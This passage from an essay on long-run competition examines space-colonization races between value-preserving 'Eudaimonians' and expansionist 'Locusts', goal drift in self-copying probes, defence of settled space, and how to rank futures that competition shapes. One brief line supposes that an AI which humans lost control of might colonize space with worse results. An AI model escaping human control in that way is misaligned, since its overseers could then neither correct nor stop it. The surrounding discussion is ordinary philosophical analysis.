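With Shulman's penalty, the sphere is far larger than the reachable universe, so the border between the two sides is nearly flat and each gets about half. A penalty of one in a billion is less harmful than it appears in the table, because the calculation leaves out luck. Random delays of a few centuries on each side would make a ten-year gap almost irrelevant and bring the shares back towards half. No plausible amount of luck makes up for a 1 percent penalty, which would leave the Eudaimonians with only a small patch around their home.

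A 1 percent penalty is much less damaging if the Eudaimonians can avoid it by behaving badly for a while. Carlsmith imagines Locusts who burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. If the Eudaimonians refused to do this from the start, they would get almost nothing. But suppose they hold half the frontier, burn everything they reach until they are halfway to the edge, and then stop burning. The outer half of the distance contains seven-eighths of the volume, so their half of that volume is 44 percent of the total. Once they slow down, the Locusts cut into their territory from the side by roughly 14 light-years for every 100 the front advances. This takes about 3 percentage points by the end, leaving the Eudaimonians with 41 percent of the reachable universe unburned.

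Halfway is close to the best point for the Eudaimonians to stop burning. If they stopped only after nine-tenths of the distance, they would keep about 13 percent. So in a finite universe, good values can keep most of what an even split would give them, even when burning gives a real advantage. The calculation assumes that both sides keep whatever they settle and that the Eudaimonians stop as planned.

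Sandberg doubts that colonists would need to burn so many resources to travel fast. He calculates that a single solar system, turned entirely into probes and energy, could send thousands of tonnes of probes at 96 percent of the speed of light towards every star in the reachable universe. Going faster would require little extra space, because the radius that colonists must first harvest grows only with the cube root of the energy per probe. Beyond a certain point, collisions with dust also make more energy of little use. He concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the region they open up.

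He makes one large exception, for rivals that have both reached the speed limit. Each extra probe then gives a rival another chance of arriving first, like a lottery ticket, so a race to send more probes can use up any amount of resources.

### Copying a goal without changing it

The Eudaimonians also need probes that still have the right goals after billions of years. Animals pass on their genes with many errors, but computers can compare several copies of their data and correct the differences. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 10^17. Since Shulman's instructions make up only a billionth of the probe's data, storing them five times would add almost nothing to the total.

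The number of generations matters as much as the accuracy with which each one copies the goal. Suppose each founding of a new colony has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal. In Hanson's model colonists stop often. If they stopped every ten light-years, they would need a billion generations to cover ten billion light-years, and almost no line would keep its original goal. Sandberg considers probes that cross the great empty regions between clusters of galaxies, which are about 300 million light-years wide. These probes would need only about 30 generations to cover the same distance, and 99.997 percent of lines would keep the goal. Fewer generations would also produce fewer variants for selection to act on.

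Mutation need not favour Locusts. A correspondent suggested to Hanson in 1998 that mutant colonists would stay put as "squatters" instead of racing on. Hanson found this plausible, but said it was unclear how much mutation there would be.

However, error correction protects only the text of an instruction, not a mind's interpretation of it. A probe told to create rich, happy lives has to decide which lives count as rich and happy, and it may have to learn a great deal along the way. Two probes with identical instructions but different experiences could reach different answers. Telling probes to wait for orders avoids some of this divergence, but then the values of whoever sends the orders must not have drifted either.

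### Objections to Shulman's argument

One commenter on Shulman's post objected that mutants inside the colonization front might do better than the rest and spread, and that settled systems might be so hard to defend that colonists would have to spend everything on weapons to survive. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are very large, and that colonists who could not hold a system for long could still quickly use up its resources on what they valued.

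The commenter also asked who would build such probes, since filling distant galaxies with happy people brings the builders no profit and probes that only copy themselves would be simpler. Shulman thought the politics would favour the Eudaimonians. Launching the first seeds would take a huge effort, and few people would rally behind a project to spread replicators for their own sake. A project meant to provide defence, scientific knowledge or a better world would get more support. He said probes might even send resources home, and that within our galaxy a slow enough journey could return a mass the size of Jupiter while using up a moderate portion of it. If he is right, Locusts may start with little or none of the frontier.

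The most disturbing objection was that the expansion might cause suffering that outweighs the happiness at its end. The probes may be conscious, and running out of energy might feel to them like starving to death. In Hanson's model, this could happen to 999,999 probes for every one that succeeds. If each failed probe suffered one unit, every new colony would have to produce about a million units of happiness to offset that suffering.

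Shulman replied that a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, while a settled star can run far more minds under better conditions. The commenter largely accepted this and said he had probably been too pessimistic. The reply works if colonists use most of their stars for welfare, but not if the Locusts win most of the stars or the Eudaimonians launch enormous numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of success.

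He also worried that varied and interesting lives are harder to specify than simple pleasure, and that a society of people leading such lives could start evolving again once the race was over. The Eudaimonians would then face competition inside their own territory. Shulman did not fully answer this worry.

### Races that everyone loses, and races that only the good lose

Carlsmith thinks discussions of competition too often confuse two ways of losing. One is a wasteful ("negative-sum") race, which an agreement could end to everyone's benefit. The other is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no inherent disadvantage. Where the assumption fails, agents with good values can lose even if nobody wastes anything.

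Sandberg's lottery tickets show the difference. Suppose two sides both want to use a galaxy worth 100 units to each of them, and each side's chance of winning it equals its share of the probes. Each does best by putting 25 units into probes, which leaves it with an even chance of winning 100 and an average gain of 25 after subtracting the probes. If they agreed to split the galaxy and launch nothing extra, each would get 50. Both sides want that deal, and the only difficulty is making sure the other side keeps it.

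If one side is instead a Locust that is glad to spend 100 on the race, any probe the other side sent would use up more than it could expect to win, so the other side does best to stay home. No treaty can help, because the Locust likes the race. But the Locust burns as much as it gains in this race, so it cannot do the same everywhere. A Locust that consumes for the sake of consuming may lose to one that consumes only as much as speeds its growth. This more disciplined Locust is therefore the more dangerous rival, and it behaves like Shulman's Eudaimonians except that it never stops.

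Carlsmith lists several other ways the assumption might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when their rivals are willing to. The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, in which case copying it would defeat the purpose. He warns against taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, since about a hundred years of evidence covers very few of the possible political strategies. Good agents may also have something fragile to protect, such as biological humans. A rival that doesn't care what its descendants want doesn't need to use resources to keep their values from drifting. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. And agents who reflect less may win by acting sooner, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

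These handicaps vary greatly in size in a race through space. Probes need not carry humans, so human frailty matters mainly at home. Keeping goals stable takes few resources if Shulman's figures are roughly right. Refusing to settle planets that already have life gives up little if life is rare. But a rule against burning galaxies could be ruinous if the rival had no such rule, as the 1 percent example showed.

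Caution may be the value that puts its holders at the greatest disadvantage. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first. If two sides' home worlds are ten light-years apart and their probes are equally fast, moving at nearly the speed of light, a side that thinks for eleven years before launching arrives second everywhere beyond its own system. Waiting helps only if it also improves the technology. Over a billion light-years, probes that are one part in a million faster make up for a delay of a thousand years.

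Shulman's idea of programming probes to follow later instructions would ease this dilemma, because a cautious civilization could launch now and decide afterwards what its probes should build. It would still have to be sure that launching was safe, since it could not easily call the probes back.

Carlsmith concedes that his case depends partly on which opponent he chooses. Almost any set of values would be at a disadvantage against some possible rival, but that rival may never be among the real competitors. Some bad agents will also have scruples, or something fragile to protect. He also thinks that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Still, he thinks competition steadily favours locust values, because wanting power for its own sake helps agents gain it. If so, the problem can arise even if there are no full-blown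 Locusts at the start.

### Can settled space defend itself?

Shulman's even split lasts only if the Eudaimonians can hold their half once they stop racing. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave about an 80 percent chance that space combat favours defenders, and concluded that doing nothing about Locusts might lose around 20 percent of the future's expected value. He argued that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly. Whoever arrives first can defend a place with a small fraction of the resources there, and an attacker would have to send far more to win. Hanson assumes much the same in his forecast.

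Sandberg describes another defense: a civilization that can turn matter into energy could destroy its resources rather than let an invader have them, which would leave the invader with a loss. He notes that this deters only invaders who want the resources. A Locust might be quite happy to see a galaxy burn, even if the defenders burned it.

The 20 percent figure assumes that Locusts take everything when attackers have the advantage and nothing when defenders do. But a strong defence protects whoever arrives first, including Locusts. If they start with a quarter of the frontier, they keep that quarter even when defenders have the advantage, and the expected loss rises to 20 + 0.25 × 80, or 40 percent. If Locusts are absent at the start and arise only later from drift or mutation, the loss could be well below 20 percent. The estimate also leaves out any resources the Eudaimonians use up to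 keep pace.

The commenter himself mentioned reasons why defence might fail. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge incoming weapons, so a safe civilization would have to build less efficient ones. An attacker might also be able to set off supernovas or turn stars into black holes. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours defence. If it doesn't, he expects an arms race in which Locusts would enjoy building the weapons.

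The worst case would be vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Greenblatt points out that without policing everywhere, someone with very few resources might be able to use it to destroy everything. The commenter who gave the 80 percent figure put the chance that an advanced civilization could cause it at perhaps 40 percent. If someone would do so in half of those cases, the risk would remove a fifth of the value that the other dangers left. Holding a share of the frontier, however large, would not protect against this, because even someone without locust values could cause it.

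Those with good values may also need to defend their resources for an extremely long time. Sandberg cites work arguing that most of the value of resources comes from using them in the very distant future, when a colder universe allows far more computation, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. The Eudaimonians would then have to guard their half almost unused while the Locusts burned theirs. If they could not trust their defences to last that long, they would have to use their half early and would get only a tiny fraction of the value it could have produced.

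### When good values keep a large share

This kind of race mostly preserves starting shares, so good values need a large share at the start. A share slightly smaller than a rival's may not be enough. Sandberg calculates that when two groups can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send equally heavy but faster probes to all the same places and win everywhere. It loses this advantage once both groups can reach the speed limit.

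Before then, the weaker group may still win by settling nearby systems and using their resources for a faster second launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years to fly there directly, but only 214 if it first gathered resources close to home. But the richer group could do the same, and would lose only if it didn't.

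Eudaimonians who start with a large share can keep most of it if their handicap delays them less over the whole race than luck does, or if they can avoid the handicap by copying the Locusts early in the journey. Their probes must also copy themselves few enough times, and accurately enough, to have the same aims at the end. Afterwards, the Eudaimonians must be able to defend what they have settled against both destruction and conquest. Shulman makes a strong case that the handicap can be tiny, and finite space is a solid reason to expect the race to end. The case for lasting defence is much weaker, since it rests mostly on the resources that travel requires and on guesses about weapons that nobody has designed.

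Several of these conditions depend on what happens before the first launch. Hanson argues that while the region around Earth is still growing fast, it can send richer and more advanced forces after any colonists who break its rules, but that it loses this ability once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far away. Sandberg warns that the ability to coordinate disappears over large distances, so bad ground rules at the start could lead to enormous waste. The parties who want to use the universe for something would have to make their agreement before they leave. The period before launch is also the last good chance to keep Locusts from leaving, though doing so involves all the dangers of control.

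## What can "good" mean if the end state is fixed?

Even if competition is unavoidable in the long run and the final state it leads to is bad, the phrase "a good outcome" still has meaning. It can describe a future that is better than the alternatives, or one that is good because of what happens before its last stage.

### Better without being good

To choose between futures, we only need to rank them. Even if none is good, some may be far better than others. The competitive futures described so far differ a great deal. Subsistence could lie just above or just below the neutral level, and in Shulman's race those with good values could keep almost half of the reachable universe or almost none of it.

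*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) uses gambles to measure how much better one future is than another. It counts an ideal future as more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between the ideal and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. Suppose someone thinks one competitive future is exactly as good as a 30 percent chance of the ideal, with extinction otherwise, and a second is only as good as a 3 percent chance. The first is then ten times as good as the second, although neither comes close to the ideal, and this comparison doesn't require deciding whether either is "good".

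This is enough to guide choices, but it may not comfort anyone who wanted to know whether the future is worth having, because even the best competitive future could be worse than extinction.

Human extinction might not leave the universe empty, though. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that a civilization of some other animal species, extraterrestrials, or an AI that humans had built and lost control of might colonize space instead, possibly with worse results. If competition is unavoidable, it should be unavoidable for them too, so the alternative to our competitive future may be theirs.

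If competition drove every future to exactly the same final state, the only differences left would be in what happened on the way.

### A good age before a bad end

Suppose ten billion people live comfortably for 10,000 years, and count each year of such a life as 1. The good age adds up to 100 trillion. Then Malthusian conditions return permanently. The population rises to a trillion, and each year of life is now slightly bad, at −0.1. The final state subtracts 100 billion a year, so it cancels the value of the good age in 1,000 years.

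| Length of the final state | Value of the final state | Value of all history |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | −10 trillion | +90 trillion |
| 1,000 years | −100 trillion | 0 |
| 10,000 years | −1,000 trillion | −900 trillion |
| 1 million years | −100,000 trillion | −99,900 trillion |

The final state dominates if three ratios multiply to more than 1: its length and its population, each relative to the good age, and how bad a year of life in it is relative to how good a year is in the good age. Here the population ratio is 100 and the badness ratio is 0.1, which multiply to 10, so the final state dominates if it lasts more than a tenth as long as the good age.

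If each year in the final state were worth +0.1 instead, a million years of it would add 100,000 trillion, and the good age would again hardly matter. But if the final state is Bostrom's mindless economy, its years add nothing, and the total value of history stays at 100 trillion however long that economy lasts. Pointing to a good age is therefore a much stronger reply to the fear of an unconscious future than to the fear of a long, miserable one.

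Delaying the final state may also help, and how much depends on whether the delay shortens it. If usable energy runs out on a fixed date, every extra year of the good age adds 10 billion and removes a year that would have subtracted 100 billion, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the bad year. If the final state instead runs on a fixed stock of energy that the good age barely uses, a delay only postpones it, and the gain is just the extra good year.

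Adding up years ignores their order, but some people think a history that declines is worse than the same events in reverse. Someone who hopes that things will turn out well "in the end" may be one of them. People with this view would give a bad ending more weight than it has in the table. But few would say that only the ending counts, and that it therefore makes no difference whether the good age lasts a century or a million years.

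### What the gathering is for

Premise 1 fixes how hard agents compete for resources, but on a value-based account the end state can still vary in what those resources are for. Christiano argued that rivals with very different aims may behave alike for a very long time. Setting aside how the workers felt, we would need to know whose aims the resources would serve before we could call that time good or bad.

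But good owners have to spend their resources eventually, and if competition is permanent and some rival saves everything, they can never do so safely. The reply therefore works better if the contest for resources ends at some point, as Shulman expects of the race through space, even if crowding continues forever.

The account also relies on Carlsmith's assumption that a future can be good only if people who care about the good have at least some power. One reason to doubt this is that processes without any aim sometimes hit narrow targets. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, gives the example of flight, which evolved more than once although no animal was trying to invent it. Similarly, a ship can reach the right island even if its crew care only about their wages. And humanity has become vastly richer over the past few centuries, mostly because people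 wanted wealth for themselves and their families.

In each case, something connects what the agents want with the result. Wings help animals reproduce, and the crew get paid only if they do their jobs. Anyone who expects goodness to arise as a by-product has to find a similar connection.

Self-interest might lead to a good future. Suppose the value of a future is the total welfare in it, welfare consists of good experiences, and having such an experience tends to convince people that it is good. Selfish people would then find the best experiences and fill their lives with them. But Forethought notes that the best experiences might be possible only for a very different kind of mind, just as a bat can't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Selfish people would have no reason to create such minds, and they might create digital servants with bad lives if that suited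 them.

Competition might also produce valuable things because they are useful. Knowledge, complex life and great feats of engineering may be valuable in themselves, and almost any competitor will need some of each. But people who want something only as a means stop acquiring it when it stops being useful. In Forethought's example, Alice wants to own as many books as possible, while Bob buys them only because being well read is useful to him, so Alice will end up with far more. If books were what mattered, a world of Bobs would have some value, but much less than a world of Alices.

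Carlsmith's assumption seems too strong if a "good" future means one worth having, but about right if it means one close to the best possible. By-products could make a future much better than nothing, and Forethought allows that they might make it very good in absolute terms, but they are unlikely to provide most of the possible value.

### Letting the descendants judge

All these arguments about whether the future is good are based on values that people hold now. Our descendants will have their own values, and perhaps they should judge the future, since they will have to live in it.

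Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) is about what those values will be. Evolution favours creatures that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted to leave many descendants relative to their rivals. Humans approximate this with a jumble of habits and desires that they understand poorly. Hanson expects later creatures to want descendants directly and to know that they do.

He thinks this holds for biological and artificial descendants alike, and under almost any social rules. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours people who are good at pleasing mobs, but only as a means to having descendants. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who are good at winning its approval. The only way out he sees is to stop evolution almost completely. That would take a strong government over the whole civilization, and he fears such a civilization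 would slowly rot.

Hanson predicts that our descendants will evolve to want descendants above all. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and he doesn't argue that evolved values would be correct. But someone could use his forecast to argue that a Malthusian future can be good, because a universe packed with our descendants might seem excellent to them even if it looks dreadful to us.

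This humility has some justification. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments, which often even the victims did not see as obviously wrong. People today may be just as blind. Some moral outlooks also favor having more descendants. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have over a billion people if American women had kept having at least four children each. On the total view, the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss.

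But survival doesn't make a value correct. Whoever wins a long competition will tend to approve of the values that won, because the winners hold them, so we can't use their approval to decide which winner to hope for. Forethought makes much the same point about the present. Whatever led to modern values also shaped modern people, so it is no surprise that they prefer these values to older ones. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might have much more authoritarian values and would probably consider them progress.

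How values change matters more. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that its members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Many outsiders think the later view is better, but the pressure doesn't make it better, since equal pressure could have pushed the church the other way. We should take it seriously if our descendants drop one of our values because they have found a mistake in our reasons, but if they drop it because its holders had fewer children, that is no reason to think it was mistaken.

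Someone who thinks there are no moral facts, only people's own attitudes, has no more reason to defer to our descendants' values. On that view, values have authority for the people who hold them.

Others could also manufacture the inhabitants' approval. Forethought imagines digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. Their enjoyment would have some value, but it would not settle whether anyone should have made them that way.

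The descendants Hanson describes might not be satisfied even by their own standard, because they care about how many descendants they have relative to their rivals. If a hundred lineages each hold 1 percent of a fixed stock of resources, and each wants a larger share, any gain for one is a loss for others, and the average lineage gains nothing. If welfare is getting what one wants, the inhabitants of this world could be deeply frustrated, even though they would have exactly the values that competition rewards.

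Hanson later changed his mind in part, and now expects evolved creatures to have values closer to ours than he had thought. In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose main job is to make a good impression. He argues that creatures declare values partly to show who their allies are, so different creatures should declare different values and hold some of them sacred.

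That is reassuring only if the creatures act on what they declare. Hanson notes that the gap between what they declare and what they do has to be smaller when others can monitor their decisions more closely. If minds could inspect one another, a creature would have to be kind to pass for kind, but it might find it easier to stop claiming to be kind.

### How high is the standard?

The puzzle's standard for "good" may also be too high. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A near-best future has at least 90 percent of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50 percent.

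Whether a future counts as mostly great depends on which futures are feasible. Suppose a world free of competition would be worth 1,000 and the best competitive future would be worth 100. If competition is unavoidable, the best feasible future is worth 100, so a future worth 60 is mostly great, even though it has only 6% of the value of the competition-free world.

But the verdict depends heavily on small doubts about whether competition is unavoidable. The 99.99th percentile leaves out only the best one in 10,000 outcomes. If the chance of escaping competition is one in 100,000, the best feasible future is still worth 100. If the chance is one in 1,000, it is worth 1,000, and the future worth 60 drops from 60 percent as good as the best to 6 percent, even though life in it is the same.

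A future worth only a small percentage of the best feasible one need not be dismal either. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free and at peace, with nature restored and very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They argue that even this might fall far short of the best, for example because a whole galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might also be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible future.

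Forethought doubts that most people will come to share exactly the right values and also want to act on them, so it puts more hope in trade. People with common-sense values might take the Milky Way while total utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Threats could spoil such bargains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

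Forethought also lists "blockers" that could prevent a mostly-great future even if nearly everyone had the right values. One is that evolutionary forces decide the future. Trade would probably not get around this blocker. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, but rivals could also use them to end wasteful races and limit their own growth. If competition is unavoidable because agreements can't hold, agreements to trade wouldn't hold either.

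Grading futures against the best feasible one can make a poor future look good. If the best feasible future were barely better than extinction, a future half as good would still count as mostly great. People who use this standard therefore also need to compare futures with extinction, or they may accept one that is hardly better than extinction.

### Can an unavoidable outcome be a catastrophe?

The choice of standard also affects whether a competitive future would be an existential catastrophe. Assadi quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that could destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. As *Are existential risks just about humanity?* explains, this includes the potential of humanity's descendants,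 so our replacement by another kind of mind would not in itself be a catastrophe.

Assadi thinks value erosion could qualify without making the future worthless, as long as it left the future dramatically worse than it could have been. Future populations could vary enormously in size and quality of life, so the best possible future may be many times better than a merely good one. If fitness and desirability match only imperfectly, competition could lead to a good future that still lacks most of the value that was possible, though he leaves open whether it would.

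However, it is odd to say that something unavoidable curtails our potential, since we never had the potential to avoid it. Greaves (2023) discusses a close parallel in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will certainly die out one day, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. She argues that extinction would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions if humanity lasted as long as physics allows, but that premature extinction would be. By the same reasoning, value erosion that nobody could have prevented is not a catastrophe, but erosion that starts earlier or goes further than it had to could be one.

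Greaves's examples of catastrophes other than extinction include a war or pandemic that leaves a much smaller humanity permanently at subsistence. A Malthusian future might have similar incomes, but it would have far more people. In most of her examples, total welfare falls massively, which might not happen if a huge population lived slightly above the neutral level.

*Existential risk and existential hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines these terms by expected value instead. Suppose a future free of competition is worth 100, a competitive one is worth 10, and the chance of avoiding competition is 30 percent, so the future's expected value is 37. If the last workable treaty then fails and competition becomes certain, the expected value drops to 10. The treaty's failure destroys 73 percent of the expected value, which makes it a good candidate for an existential catastrophe. When competition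 takes hold, perhaps centuries later, the expected value doesn't fall again. If the chance of avoiding competition was zero all along, the expected value was always 10 and there was no catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord pair existential risk with "existential hope", the chance of something extremely good. Someone who thinks Malthusian competition is almost certain could treat escape from it as an existential hope. If a competitive future has a value of 10 and escape has a value of 100, a 1 percent chance of escape gives an expected value of 10.9. Discovering a reliable way out would raise that to 100.

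### Choices today if the puzzle stands

If both premises are true, nobody should spend effort trying to prevent competition altogether. Assadi measures the tractability of value erosion by how far effort would reduce its probability, so if erosion is certain regardless of effort, its tractability is zero. But this measure leaves out how much value is lost, and erosion that is certain could still destroy much less in some futures than in others.

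In the example of the good age and the bad end, suppose someone could improve each year of the million-year final state from −0.1 to −0.09. That would add 10,000 trillion, a hundred times the value of the good age. Small improvements to the final state could therefore matter far more than a longer good age, if competition did not undo them.

The potential gain from improving the future depends on how much competitive futures differ in quality. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives this century, which he puts above 80 percent, from the quality of the future if it does, which he puts below 10 percent of the best feasible. With figures of 80 and 10 percent, the expected value is 8 percent of the best feasible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16. He adds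 that it is probably harder to make progress on quality than on survival.

Now suppose competition caps every future at 12 percent on the same scale. Improving the future could then add at most 1.6 percentage points, slightly less than the 2 points from guaranteed survival. If competitive futures could reach 40 percent, improving them could add much more. If the typical competitive future is worse than extinction, making survival more likely does harm unless someone also improves the future that follows, or unless whoever took our place would do even worse.

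*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives a reason to doubt that the safest plan is to ensure survival and leave everything else to wiser descendants. Most of the expected harm plausibly comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could make now. Under strong competition, even wise descendants might lose their resources to rivals if they acted on what they had learned.

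Forethought recommends acting mainly on the assumption that many people could converge on the same values after reflection. People who trust nobody else's values might instead conclude that they should seek power for themselves. Forethought imagines someone who holds a billionth of all power and multiplies it a hundredfold. If nobody else's values would ever match theirs, this would raise the future's value from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what it would be if they held all the power. If many people would converge on their values after reflection, they could probably do more good by slightly improving everyone's prospects.

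Similar reasoning applies to anyone who is not quite certain of premise 1. Suppose a person is 90 percent sure that competition is unavoidable, and values a future without competition at 100 and a future with it at 10. Work that would raise the chance of escape by one percentage point, if escape is possible, adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 90, or 0.09, to the expected value. That is about as much as making every competitive future 1 percent better. If the work also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny, valued at 0, by one percentage point, the expected loss would be at least 0.1, and the person would do better not to do the work.
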